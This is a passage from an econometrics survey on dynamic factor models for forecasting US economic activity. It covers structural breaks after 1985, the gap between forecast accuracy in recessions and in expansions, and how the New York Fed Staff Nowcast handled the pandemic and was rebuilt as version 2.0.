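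The results from longer samples count against this explanation. In an earlier version of the paper, D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2005) repeated the test recursively, using all the data since 1959. These are the factor model's MSEs relative to the autoregression at 12 months:

| Target | Ten-year windows, 1971–84 | Ten-year windows, 1985–2002 | All past data, 1971–84 | All past data, 1985–2002 |
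|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.45 | 1.24 | 0.43 | 1.38 |
| Personal income | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.81 | 1.09 |
| Unemployment | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Employment | 0.60 | 1.24 | 0.56 | 1.17 |

Using all past data instead of short windows lowered the factor model's MSE for industrial production after 1985 by 13%, so the short windows had probably made its forecasts less accurate. But the change lowered the autoregression's MSE by 22%, which made the factor model even less accurate relative to the autoregression.

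Longer samples may instead produce outdated coefficients. In January 1990, 26 of the 31 years of available data came from before 1985. Until 1995, even the ten-year windows included data from before 1985. So the factor model may have failed mainly because of noisy coefficients in one test and outdated coefficients in the other.

### Lower volatility or changed relationships

Lower volatility raises a relative MSE only if the predictable part of growth shrinks proportionally more than the rest. Suppose growth has a variance of 40 and the factors can predict half of it, so the relative MSE is 0.5. If both halves shrink to a quarter of their size, the ratio stays at 0.5. If the predictable part falls to 2 and the rest to 10, the ratio rises to 10/12, or 0.83. Even then, a forecaster who knew the right coefficients would do no worse than one who predicted constant growth, so a ratio well above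 1 suggests that the coefficients were noisy or out of date.

D'Agostino and colleagues tried to separate changes in volatility from changes in the relationships between variables. They fitted a vector autoregression to three factors and the target in each period. They then simulated data with one period's coefficients and the other period's error variances. The table shows the resulting mean squared errors relative to that of a constant forecast.

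| Coefficients | Error variances | Industrial production | Personal income | Employment | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1985 | Before 1985 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| After 1985 | After 1985 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Before 1985 | After 1985 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 1.08 |
| After 1985 | Before 1985 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 1.03 |

Industrial production, personal income and employment are at least as predictable as before 1985 when the model combines post-1985 variances with pre-1985 coefficients. They become less predictable with post-1985 coefficients, regardless of which period's variances are used. This supports the view that the relationships changed.

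The exercise is a rough guide, though, because its model does not reproduce the original results closely. With the early coefficients and variances, the model's ratio for industrial production is 0.83, while the direct forecasts had ratios between 0.43 and 0.65, depending on the horizon. For unemployment, the model shows no advantage in the early period.

### The weaker signal from the term spread

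One relationship that weakened is the link between output and the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The spread tends to narrow when a central bank raises short-term rates, and a negative spread has often preceded a recession. D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2006) attribute much of the loss of predictability in real activity to this weaker link, in an analysis that the 2009 version of their paper omits.

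The explanation fits the earlier results on the second factor, which Stock and Watson linked to interest-rate spreads. That factor produced most of the gain in their 2002 experiment, but its counterpart in Hamilton, Ma and Xi's tests made forecasts of industrial production worse in 1997–2014.

In a study of the United States and other advanced economies, Chinn and Kucko (2015) likewise find that the yield curve, which plots interest rates by maturity, predicted activity less well in the second half of their sample. They also find some recovery before the Great Recession. Haubrich (2020), in *Does the Yield Curve Predict Output?*, reviews evidence that how well the spread forecasts American GDP growth varies by period and appears to depend on monetary policy. If a central bank changes how it responds to inflation and output, the same spread can imply a different outlook for growth.

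### Stable factors, unstable forecasting equations

A forecasting equation can break even if the factors and loadings are unaffected. In the one-factor model described earlier, the best forecast gives the factor a coefficient of $\lambda_i(\psi-\delta_i)$, where $\psi$ and $\delta_i$ are the persistence of the factor and of the idiosyncratic component. Suppose the loading is 1, $\delta_i$ is 0.2, and $\psi$ falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The right coefficient then falls from 0.6 to 0.2, although each series still responds to the factor as before. A forecaster who keeps the old coefficient will overreact to the factor.

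Stock and Watson (2009), in *Forecasting in Dynamic Factor Models Subject to Structural Instability*, tested 144 quarterly American series for 1959–2006 for a single break, assumed to fall at the start of 1984. They estimated four factors on the full sample and compared each series' coefficients before and after that date. At the 5% level, they rejected stable factor loadings for 41% of the series and stable four-quarter-ahead forecasting equations for 84%. For GDP, they did not reject stable loadings, but rejected a stable forecasting equation even at the 1% level.

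The coefficients on the factors changed in 72% of the forecasting equations, far more often than the loadings did. Stock and Watson take this as a sign that the factors' own dynamics changed, but say that further analysis is needed to confirm it.

The 84% may be too high. Successive four-quarter targets overlap, and tests that correct for this with standard formulas tend to reject too often in samples of this size. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, recommend bootstrap critical values for tests of breaks in regressions, while Stock and Watson used standard critical values. Stock and Watson also acknowledge that they chose 1984 because economists had already noticed changes around that date.

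The size of the errors better shows how much the break matters. The next table compares a forecasting equation with the same coefficients throughout to one with separate coefficients for each period. Both use the full-sample factors. The figures are approximate MSEs relative to a constant forecast, calculated from Stock and Watson's published errors and standard deviations.

| Target | Same coefficients, to 1983 | Same coefficients, from 1984 | Separate coefficients, to 1983 | Separate coefficients, from 1984 |
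|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Industrial production | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

The equation explains little of GDP growth after 1984 if its coefficients are the same throughout, but almost as much as before if they are estimated separately for each period. This suggests that the panel still contained the information about GDP growth, but that the old coefficients no longer fit.

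However, these measures of fit are in-sample, so they overstate how well the flexible equation would have forecast. It fits nine coefficients to 92 overlapping quarters, using data that a forecaster in 1986 would not yet have had.

Stock and Watson then re-estimated the factors separately for each period, which did not help. After 1984, this raised the MSE for GDP by 17% and the average MSE across the panel by 7%. The period-specific version had only three factors, a disadvantage when comparing fit, but the conclusions were the same when both versions had the same number of factors. They therefore favour estimating the factors on all the data while letting the forecasting coefficients change.

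### Why changes in loadings can average out

Estimating the factors on the full sample can work even when many loadings change, because random changes mostly cancel when the series are averaged. Suppose 100 series each have a loading of 1 on a single factor, and at some date each loading rises or falls by 0.5 at random. The average loading typically changes by only about 0.05, so the average of the series measures nearly the same factor as before. If every loading rises by 0.5, the changes don't cancel, and the average becomes 1.5 times the factor.

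*Consistent Factor Estimation in Dynamic Factor Models with Structural Instability* (Bates, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, 2012) derives how much instability is possible before principal components estimates lose their usual properties. The estimates keep their usual rate of convergence after a one-time break if the number of affected series grows no faster than √N. They also remain consistent if each loading follows its own random walk, provided the steps shrink faster than 1/√T. Stock and Watson's 2002 theorem required much smaller steps, of order 1/T.

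Under the √N condition, if a panel grows from 100 series to 400, the number of series with breaks can at most double. Breaks in a fixed share of the panel, such as the 41% that Stock and Watson found, would violate this condition. Still, in simulations based on Stock and Watson's panel, Bates and colleagues found that unstable loadings did limited damage to the estimated factors and the forecasts but had a larger effect on the estimated number of factors.

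### Large breaks create extra factors

A break that affects a fixed share of the loadings can make one factor look like two. Suppose the loadings change from $\lambda_{1i}$ to $\lambda_{2i}$ at date τ. Define $g_{1t}$ as the factor before τ and zero afterwards, and $g_{2t}$ as zero before τ and the factor afterwards. Then

$$X_{it}=\lambda_{1i}g_{1t}+\lambda_{2i}g_{2t}+e_{it}.$$

The loadings in this equation never change, but it has two factors. Breitung and Eickmeier showed in 2011 that a model with r factors and one large break in its loadings is equivalent to a stable model with between r and 2r factors. Econometricians call the factors in the stable model pseudo-factors.

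If all the loadings change in the same proportion, no extra factor appears, because the existing factor just becomes larger or smaller after the break. *Taxonomy and Estimation of Multiple Breakpoints in High-Dimensional Factor Models* (2025) distinguishes these "rotational" breaks from "singular" ones and gives a criterion for counting the breaks when a panel may contain both types.

Stock and Watson's results could also reflect pseudo-factors. They judged that the full sample had four factors and each period three, a difference that a large break could produce. The full-sample factors also reproduced each period's factors closely, with squared canonical correlations of at least 0.91. (Canonical correlations measure how well combinations of one set of variables match combinations of another.) But pseudo-factors would do this even if the loadings had changed a great deal, since $g_{2t}$ is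 the true factor after the break.

The 41% figure for loadings may therefore be too low. As Boldea and Hall explain, tests on individual series can miss a large common break because the estimated factors absorb it. Han and Inoue's 2015 test avoids this problem by comparing the covariance matrix of the estimated factors before and after the break. In the example, the variance of $g_{1t}$ drops to zero at τ, which reveals the break.

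Pseudo-factors do little harm to forecasts if the forecaster keeps enough of them. *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (2025) uses the same rewriting to show that its large-sample results for factor-augmented regressions still hold when the loadings break, with 2r factors in place of r. The drawback is that the forecaster has more coefficients to estimate.

### How much old data to keep

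Some breaks in the loadings distort the forecasting equation. Suppose the average loading rises from 1 to 1.5 halfway through the sample, and growth always responds to the true factor with a coefficient of 1. After the break, the estimated factor is 1.5 times the true one, so its coefficient should fall to 0.67. A regression on the whole sample gives about 0.77, which is 15% too high. Massacci and Kapetanios (2021), in *Forecasting in Factor Augmented Regressions under Structural Change*, analyse this problem for factors estimated by averaging. The problem disappears if the regression uses only data from after the break.

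Corradi and Swanson's 2014 test, which Boldea and Hall describe, checks jointly for changes in the factor loadings and the forecasting coefficients. It compares the full-sample covariance between the target and the estimated factors with the same covariance in a rolling window. A significant result indicates that the loadings, the coefficients or both have changed, but does not show which.

In Massacci and Kapetanios's simulations, using only data after the latest break usually gave more accurate forecasts than expanding or rolling windows, but the gain depended on the size and timing of the breaks. When the forecasting equation had not changed and the breaks in the loadings cancelled out on average, the expanding window was best.

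Keeping data from before a break can bias a forecasting model's coefficients, but discarding it leaves a shorter sample and noisier estimates. Suppose a regression on one factor has 100 quarters of data before the break and independent errors with the same variance as the factor. If the true coefficient changes by 0.4, discarding the old data lowers the expected error once about seven quarters have passed since the break. If the coefficient changes by 0.2, this takes about 33 quarters, or more than eight years.

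Stock and Watson recommend reducing the noise by estimating the factors on all the data and discarding old data only for the forecasting equation. D'Agostino and colleagues did not test this combination. They estimated both steps on ten-year windows or, in their recursive forecasts, on all the data available at the time. The poor results after 1985 therefore do not rule out that the combination would have done better.

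## Factor forecasts in recessions and expansions

Factor models of the American economy have usually forecast better than autoregressions in recessions and often worse in expansions. This complicates comparing forecasts before and after 1985, because D'Agostino and colleagues' earlier period contained three recessions, two of them severe, while their later one contained two mild ones.

Chauvet and Potter (2013), in *Forecasting Output*, compared real-time forecasts of US GDP growth separately for recessions and expansions, from the first quarter of 1992 to the last quarter of 2010. They measured each forecast against an AR(2) benchmark. The other models included two nonlinear autoregressions, ordinary and Bayesian vector autoregressions, and an autoregression that used a regime-switching factor model. They also included the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters and a dynamic stochastic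 general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which derives its forecasts from a theory of how households and firms behave.

All the models had larger errors in recessions than in expansions. In expansions, none clearly improved on the AR(2). In recessions, only the regime-switching factor model and the Blue Chip survey were significantly more accurate than the benchmark, according to *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time* (Siliverstovs, 2017). The DSGE model was slightly better, but not significantly, and the vector autoregressions were worse. The period has only two recessions, which cover about 11 of its 76 quarters, so the recession ranking depends on very little data.

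### How a regime-switching factor model works

In an ordinary dynamic factor model, the factor follows the same equation in good times and bad. A regime-switching model lets its average level depend on the state of the economy:

$$f_t=\mu_{S_t}+\psi f_{t-1}+\eta_t.$$

Here $S_t$ is 0 in an expansion and 1 in a recession. The state is unobserved, and the model assumes that it changes with fixed probabilities. Hamilton applied this idea to output growth in 1989, and Chauvet combined it with a factor model in 1998. Chauvet and Potter added the recession probability from such a model to an autoregression for GDP growth.

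Suppose for simplicity that the forecaster knows the factor and that it doesn't depend on its own past. It averages 0.5 in expansions and −1.5 in recessions, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. An expansion has a 95% chance of continuing into the next quarter, and a recession a 75% chance. If last quarter's recession probability was 5%, this quarter's is 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 8.5%, before any new data arrive. The forecaster then uses Bayes' rule to update this probability after seeing the factor. The last column assumes that GDP grows by 3% a year on average in expansions and shrinks by 2% in recessions.

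| Factor this quarter | Recession probability this quarter | Recession probability next quarter | Growth forecast for next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 7% | 2.63% |
| −1 | 20% | 19% | 2.04% |
| −2 | 65% | 51% | 0.47% |

A fall in the factor from 0 to −1 lowers the forecast by about 0.6 points, and a further fall to −2 lowers it by about 1.6. In a linear model, the two falls would have the same effect. The regime-switching model can therefore react strongly to very bad data without overreacting to ordinary fluctuations. But the forecaster must estimate the recession average, and the chance that a recession continues, from the few recessions in the sample.

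### How a few quarters decide the average

Siliverstovs ran a longer real-time test, from the first quarter of 1985 to the third quarter of 2011, in which 14 of the 107 quarters were in recession. The test compared an AR(2) with several other models, including a Bayesian regression on 12 monthly indicators such as employment, business surveys and stock prices. The regression also combines many series, though it isn't a factor model. The table gives root mean squared errors for recessions and expansions, in percentage points of annualised growth.

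| Date of forecast | AR(2), expansions | 12 indicators, expansions | AR(2), recessions | 12 indicators, recessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the quarter | 1.71 | 1.70 | 4.34 | 3.71 |
| One month later | 1.71 | 1.68 | 3.80 | 2.63 |
| Two months later | 1.69 | 1.71 | 3.75 | 1.59 |
| Just after the quarter | 1.69 | 1.63 | 3.73 | 1.56 |

The indicators barely improved forecasts in expansions, but in recessions they cut the typical error by 58% once the quarter had ended. At that point, recessions were no harder to forecast than expansions, which qualifies Chauvet and Potter's finding that recessions are much harder. In expansions, the AR(2) was hardly better than a forecast of constant growth, so most of the variation in growth that any of these models could predict occurred in recessions. Garciga and Knotek (2017), in *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates*, also found their largest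 improvements in recessions and modest ones in expansions.

A full-sample average can hide this difference between expansions and recessions, as it hid the change after 1985. Suppose a test covers 100 quarters, ten of them in recession. The autoregression has a mean squared error of 4 in expansions and 36 in recessions, and the factor model has 5 in expansions and 18 in recessions.

| Phase | Quarters | Total squared error, autoregression | Total squared error, factor model | Relative MSE |
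|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansions | 90 | 360 | 450 | 1.25 |
| Recessions | 10 | 360 | 180 | 0.50 |
| All | 100 | 720 | 630 | 0.875 |

The factor model has a lower MSE overall even though its MSE is 25% higher in the phase that covers 90% of the quarters. In general, the full-sample relative MSE is a weighted average of the ratios for the two phases:

$$R=w\,R_{rec}+(1-w)\,R_{exp},$$

where w is the share of the benchmark's total squared error that comes from recessions. In the example, w is one half, although recessions make up only a tenth of the quarters.

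The gains in Siliverstovs's results are just as concentrated in recessions. For forecasts made just after the quarter ends, the 14 recession quarters account for 42% of the AR(2)'s squared error and about 90% of the reduction in that error from using the 12 indicators.

### The test on 216 series

Siliverstovs and Wochner (2020), in *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters*, looked for the same pattern in 216 quarterly American series from FRED-QD. Their design follows a 2012 test by Stock and Watson. The benchmark is an AR(4), and the factor model adds the current values of five principal components extracted from 102 disaggregated series. Siliverstovs and Wochner estimated both models recursively on revised data that begin in 1960, and forecast each series from 1985 to the middle of 2018.

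The recession dates are the official ones from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), but each recession is extended at the longer horizons. At the four-quarter horizon, each recession has three added quarters, because growth over four quarters stays low for a while after a recession ends. The table gives relative RMSEs for the median series and the share of series for which the factor model was more accurate.

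| Horizon | Median, expansions | Median, recessions | Factor model better, expansions | Factor model better, recessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.009 | 0.953 | 38.9% | 62.0% |
| Two quarters | 1.038 | 0.943 | 25.0% | 63.0% |
| Four quarters | 1.065 | 0.913 | 24.5% | 69.4% |

The median ratio at four quarters was 1.006 over the whole period, which suggests little difference overall, but for roughly 45% of the series the factor model was more accurate than the autoregression only in recessions. It was more accurate in both phases for about 20% and in neither for about 30%. It generally forecast production, employment and the national accounts well, but did poorly for exchange rates and many price series. For consumer prices at four quarters, it was about 20% less accurate than the autoregression even in recessions.

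The results for real GDP are more extreme than those for the median series. These are again relative RMSEs:

| Horizon | All quarters | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.018 | 1.166 | 0.768 |
| Two quarters | 0.951 | 1.227 | 0.707 |
| Four quarters | 0.911 | 1.230 | 0.756 |

At the four-quarter horizon, the factor model's MSE was 17% lower than the autoregression's over the whole period. It was 43% lower in recessions but 51% higher in expansions. The weighted-average formula implies that recessions accounted for about 73% of the autoregression's squared error, though they covered only about 23 of the 131 quarters, even with the three extra quarters counted for each recession.

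At least for GDP, the factor model performs worse in expansions than Siliverstovs and Wochner suggest when they describe the two models as typically indistinguishable. Their tests are one-sided and can show that the factor model is significantly better, but not that it is significantly worse. The factor model's MSE is 51% higher, which is a serious loss of accuracy even if chance explains part of it.

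The noisy and outdated coefficients suspected of causing the losses after 1985 may also be a cause here. In expansions, a one-factor version outperformed the five-factor model for almost all the series, which suggests that noise was partly responsible.

The difference between phases persisted when Siliverstovs and Wochner changed the recession dates, used rolling windows or tried other benchmarks. An estimator that allows for the overlap between successive targets did reduce the loss in expansions, lowering the four-quarter ratio for GDP from 1.230 to 1.065. In recessions, the ratio rose slightly, from 0.756 to 0.776. But the new ratios use an autoregression estimated in the same way, and the new estimator made the autoregression less accurate for most series at the longer horizons.

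### Few recessions, dated afterwards

With perfect knowledge of the phase, using the autoregression in expansions and the factor model in recessions would lower the relative MSE for GDP at four quarters from 0.83 to about 0.69. However, the NBER usually announces the start or end of a recession many months later, and a forecast for next year requires knowing next year's phase. A forecaster who knew that a recession was coming could make better use of that information by predicting lower growth.

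Missing a recession raises the expected squared error more than wrongly predicting one. In the example with 100 quarters, using the factor model instead of the autoregression lowers the expected squared error by 18 in a recession and raises it by 1 in an expansion. The factor model is therefore the better choice whenever the probability of a recession is above 1/19, or about 5%. Since recessions make up 10% of the quarters in the example, a forecaster with no information about the phase should use the factor model in every quarter, despite its poor record in expansions.

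A bigger problem is that the 1985–2018 sample includes only three American recessions, which began in 1990, 2001 and 2007. The last was by far the deepest. All 216 series went through the same three recessions, so they are not 216 independent tests. Siliverstovs and Wochner also started the forecasts in 1980, which added two recessions and strengthened the results. But factor models forecast well in general during that earlier period, so the added recessions don't clearly separate the effect of recessions from that of the period. All these tests end before the pandemic recession.

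### The forecaster's dilemma

Selecting quarters by what later happened can also make a biased forecast look good. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this with simulated data. The outcome is the sum of a predictable part μ, with variance 1/3, and noise with variance 2/3. The perfect forecast is μ, and the "extremist" forecast is μ + 2.5. The table gives their mean squared errors.

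| Forecast | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, μ | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Constant, 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist, μ + 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecast is very inaccurate overall but the most accurate of the three for extreme outcomes, because much of an extreme outcome's size usually comes from unpredictable noise. When the outcome is 2, μ averages only 0.67, so the perfect forecast is typically 1.33 too low. The extremist forecast averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high.

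Recessions are a selection of this kind, since the NBER dates them by looking at what happened to output, employment and income. A forecaster could therefore seem to predict recessions well by always forecasting low growth. In the 100-quarter example, suppose the autoregression's forecasts are on average 4 points too high in recessions and 0.44 points too low in expansions, which makes them unbiased overall. Subtracting 1 point from every forecast lowers the MSE from 36 to 29 in recessions and raises it from 4 to 5.9 in expansions, giving relative MSEs of 0.81 and 1.47. These look much like the results for a factor model, even though subtracting a constant adds no information to the forecasts.

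The full-sample ratio can be used to detect this bias. It is 1.14 in this example, because adding a constant bias to an unbiased forecast always raises its MSE. For GDP at two and four quarters, the factor model's full-sample ratios were below 1, and Siliverstovs and Wochner found both gains significant at the 5% level. Pessimism alone would not produce these gains unless the autoregression had been too optimistic on average. The evidence is weaker for GDP at one quarter and for the median series, where the full-sample ratio was about 1 or slightly higher. In those cases, some of the apparent skill in recessions could come from bias or from forecasts that vary more.

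Lerch and colleagues also show that, in real data, selecting periods by their outcome can reverse the ranking of two models. They compared real-time forecasts of US GDP growth for 1985–2011 from an ordinary autoregression and from one whose coefficients and volatility change over time. Both models forecast a whole probability distribution. They scored each forecast with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far the distribution was from the outcome. Lower scores are better.

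| Score, four-quarter horizon | Ordinary autoregression | Time-varying autoregression |
|---|---|---|
| All quarters | 0.359 | 0.329 |
| Only quarters with growth below 0.1% | 0.870 | 0.970 |
| All quarters, weighted towards low growth | 0.068 | 0.062 |

The ordinary autoregression looks better if one keeps only the bad quarters, although these are just 10% of the sample. The last row is their solution:

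$$\int w(z)\left(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\right)^2dz.$$

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that growth will be at or below z, and the indicator is 1 if actual growth y was at or below z and 0 otherwise. The weight w(z) is 1 for z up to 0.1% and 0 above that. The score emphasises low growth but still covers every quarter, so it penalises the false alarms of a forecaster who always predicts a slump.

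Most tests of factor models use point forecasts, for which there is no obvious equivalent. A test can still legitimately group quarters by something known when the forecast was made. For example, it could compare the models in all quarters for which the predicted probability of a recession was above 30%.

### Using recession probabilities in advance

Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2025), in *State-Dependent Forecasting of Economic Activity*, put a recession probability directly into the forecasting equation, much as Chauvet and Potter had done. Their model has no factors. It predicts the probability of a recession h quarters ahead from the term spread, $TS_t$, using a probit regression, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1:

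$$P_{t,h}=\Phi(a_h+\gamma_hTS_t),\qquad \hat y_{t+h}=\alpha_h+\rho_hy_t+\delta_hP_{t,h}.$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since the term spread is available immediately and is not revised, a forecaster can calculate the probability without waiting for the NBER. Estimating the probit still requires the official dates, so Kotchoni and Stevanovic updated the models only when the NBER announced a turning point.

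Kotchoni and Stevanovic tested the forecasts on real-time data from the last quarter of 1981 to the last quarter of 2015. Four quarters ahead, the forecasts' mean squared error was 0.87 times that of an AR(1) overall and 0.73 times in recessions. The p-values were 0.05 and 0.08, but Kotchoni and Stevanovic warn against relying on them because there were only 16 recession quarters. The recession figure, unlike the overall one, is also subject to the forecaster's dilemma.

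A comparison with a simpler model suggests why the probability helped. When the term spread entered the equation directly, without the probit, the implied relative MSE against the AR(1) was 0.74 in recessions but 0.99 overall. The two versions were about equally accurate in recessions, but the version with the probability did much better in expansions. When a recession is very unlikely, the probability stays close to zero and changes in the spread hardly affect the forecast, whereas in the linear version they have the same effect at all times.

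These gains apply to the final revised GDP figures. In predicting the first published figures, the model was less accurate than the AR(1) at every horizon over the whole period, although it did better in recessions. Its average forecasts also missed the depth of the 2007–09 recession by a wide margin. Kotchoni and Stevanovic calculated a second set of forecasts that assumed a recession, and these were closer to actual growth in the worst quarters, at the end of 2008 and the start of 2009.

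## The New York Fed Staff Nowcast and the pandemic

The New York Fed Staff Nowcast is a weekly estimate of US GDP growth from a dynamic factor model. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York launched it in April 2016, suspended it in September 2021 after the pandemic made the data too volatile for the model, and released a new version on 8 September 2023. Because the bank publishes every update, readers can compare the forecasts it issued with the simulated ones that most papers report.

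### The system in use

*The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes the current version, which uses data from 1985 onwards for 35 series, far fewer than the 200 or so in Giannone, Reichlin and Small's model. Thirty-two of the 35 are monthly, including payroll employment, retail sales, industrial production, housing starts, exports, consumer prices and six business survey indexes. The other three are quarterly: GDP, gross domestic income and unit labour costs.

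Every series loads on a global factor. Three more factors each affect one group of series: a "soft" factor for surveys, a "labor" factor, and a "nominal" factor for prices and other series in current dollars. These group factors absorb the correlation among similar series, which can otherwise distort a common factor, as it did in the car-industry example. A fifth factor, for COVID, is active only from March to September 2020.

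The bank re-estimates the model's parameters on the first Wednesday of each quarter. It updates the nowcast every Friday and publishes how much each release contributed to the change. On 20 August 2021, for example, the nowcast for the third quarter fell from 3.8% to 3.5%. Retail sales lowered it by 0.39 points, the Empire State manufacturing survey by 0.14 and housing starts by 0.11, according to investingLive's *NY Fed Nowcast estimate for 3Q growth lowered to 3.5% from 3.8%* (2021). Other releases, including industrial production and building permits, added about 0.3 points.

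Surveys usually move the nowcast most. In a simulation of the current version for 2017–19, they accounted for 21% of its total movement, labour data for 14%, and retail and consumption data for 11%.

### The second quarter of 2026

The bank starts to nowcast a quarter about a month before it begins, so for some weeks it publishes figures for two quarters at once. Two such updates from before the end of April 2026 include early nowcasts for the second quarter. Newsquawk's *NY Fed GDP Nowcast (Q1 2026)* gives 2.81%, up from 2.75%, and Newsquawk's *NY Fed GDPNowcast Q1 26* gives 2.67%, down from 2.68%. Small changes are normal at this stage because few releases cover the new quarter yet.

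The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) published its first estimate of US GDP growth for the quarter, 1.5%, on 30 July in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). By 7 October the official figure was 2.2%, according to *The U.S. Economy*, a presentation by the New York Fed's director of research (Athreya, 2026). The nowcast of 2.81% was therefore 1.3 percentage points above the first estimate but only 0.6 points above the revised one.

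### Extreme observations in a model with constant variances

The first version of the Staff Nowcast held the variances of the factor shocks and the idiosyncratic components constant. In April 2020, payroll employment fell by about 20 million. A model with constant variances treats such a month as a draw from the same distribution as any other month, so that one observation can dominate the estimates.

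Consider how it affects a loading. Suppose the forecaster has 180 ordinary months, matching the 15 years of data that the old version used, with a factor of variance 1 and a series whose loading is 0.5. Then comes a month in which the factor is −20 and the series is −30, of which −10 comes from the factor and −20 from noise. Regressing the series on the factor now gives

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{180\times0.5+(-20)(-30)}{180+(-20)^2}=\frac{690}{580}\approx1.19.$$

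One month of data has more than doubled the estimated loading, so the forecaster would then expect this series to respond more than twice as strongly to every future change in the factor.

Estimates of the factor's dynamics are just as fragile. If the factor has an autocorrelation of 0.7 over the 180 ordinary months, then falls to −20 and rebounds to +10 before returning to zero, the estimated coefficient becomes

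$$\hat\psi=\frac{180\times0.7+(-20)(10)}{180+(-20)^2+10^2}=\frac{-74}{680}\approx-0.11.$$

A persistent factor now appears to have no persistence. Even with the correct loading, a single error of −20 also raises the estimated noise variance from 1 to about 3.2, so the filter would give the series too little weight in normal months.

The forecasts the bank issued in 2020 captured only about half of the collapse and half of the rebound. On 10 July, after the second quarter had ended, the nowcast for that quarter was −15.3%, as Sengezer (2020) reported in *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 stands at -15.3%*. The first official figure was −32.9%, and a day after its release the nowcast was still about −13.75%, according to The Money Illusion's *Nowcast bleg* (2020). For the third quarter, the nowcast was 15.6% on 11 September, according to FXStreet's *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast unchanged at 15.6% for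 Q3* (2020). Seven weeks later, the BEA announced growth of 33.1%.

The bank kept publishing for another year. In September 2021 it said it would pause "while we continue to work on methodological improvements", citing volatile data and uncertainty about the pandemic. SWFI's *FRBNY Suspends Nowcast Reporting Due to Volatility in Data* reproduces the statement. Other institutions had the same problem. Gómez Loscos, González and Pacce (2025), in *Short-term real-time forecasting during turbulent times*, propose a new specification of a factor model for Spanish GDP because higher volatility had made nowcasting models less accurate.

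### Version 2.0

When it relaunched the model, the New York Fed said that advances in time-series econometrics had made it possible to handle volatile data better. The new measurement equation is

$$X_t=\mu+\iota g_t+\Lambda F_t+e_t,$$

where μ contains each series' constant mean, $g_t$ is the long-run growth trend and ι is a vector of ones and zeros that confines the trend to output series. The factors and idiosyncratic components follow

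$$F_t=\Phi_1F_{t-1}+\dots+\Phi_4F_{t-4}+\sigma_{F,t}\,s_{F,t}\,\eta_t,\qquad e_{it}=\delta_ie_{i,t-1}+\sigma_{i,t}\,s_{i,t}\,\nu_{it}.$$

The model multiplies the random terms η and ν, which have a variance of 1, by a volatility σ that changes gradually and an outlier term s that can jump for one month. It also lets one factor respond to earlier values of another, whereas in the old version each factor depended only on its own past.

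**Stochastic volatility** means that the variance follows its own random path:

$$\ln\sigma_t^2=\ln\sigma_{t-1}^2+\gamma\upsilon_t,$$

where $\upsilon_t$ is a standard normal shock. If γ is 0.1, a typical shock changes the variance by about 10% in a month. This suits a gradual change such as the Great Moderation but not April 2020. To raise the standard deviation twentyfold, the variance has to rise by a factor of 400, which would take 60 such shocks in the same direction.

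The outlier term handles sudden jumps. It equals 1 in most months and occasionally takes a value between 2 and 5. A value of 5 multiplies that month's variance by 25 and leaves the next month's unchanged. In the loading example, an outlier of 5 combined with a volatility of 4 would give the extreme month a noise standard deviation of 20. A regression that weights each month by the inverse of its noise variance would then give that month 1/400 of its former weight, lowering the estimated loading from 1.19 to 0.51.

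The new version of the model treats long-run growth as a random walk, $g_t=g_{t-1}+\gamma_g\upsilon_{g,t}$. When the monthly data are close to normal, the factors are near zero and the nowcast is close to the long-run rate, so an error in that rate affects every quarter. If trend growth has fallen from 3.5% to 2% and the model uses a constant average of 2.75%, its nowcasts will be 0.75 percentage points too high in ordinary times. The old version limited this problem by discarding data older than 15 years, whereas the new one keeps all data since 1985 and allows the trend and the variances to change over time.

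The changing variances also affect how the Kalman filter responds to a surprise. In a simple example, a series has a loading of 1 and a noise variance that is normally 4, the factor has a forecast variance of 1, and the published figure is 20 below the prediction.

| Source of the extra variance | Factor variance | Noise variance | Gain | Change in factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (constant variances) | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | −4.0 |
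| The series alone | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | −0.2 |
| The factor | 25 | 4 | 0.86 | −17.2 |

The other series help distinguish noise from a movement in the factor. If only one series is far from its prediction, the likely cause is noise, perhaps from a strike. If many related series miss their predictions in the same direction, the factor itself has probably moved. With constant variances, the filter gives the same wrong answer in both situations.

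Because of these nonlinear terms, the bank estimates the model by simulation. A Gibbs sampler repeatedly draws the factors, the variances and each group of parameters in turn, and the spread of the draws gives probability bands for the nowcast.

### Accuracy in simulated history

Almuzara and colleagues tested version 2.0 by reconstructing the nowcasts it would have produced starting in the second quarter of 2006, using the data as they stood each week. The table gives mean squared errors against the BEA's first estimate of annualised growth. "Before the pandemic" ends in 2019, and "after" runs from the last quarter of 2020 to the first quarter of 2023.

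| Time before the first estimate | Version 2.0, before the pandemic | Old version, before the pandemic | Version 2.0, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks | 2.2 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| Four weeks | 1.5 | 1.4 | 6.5 |
| One day | 1.3 | 1.5 | 7.7 |

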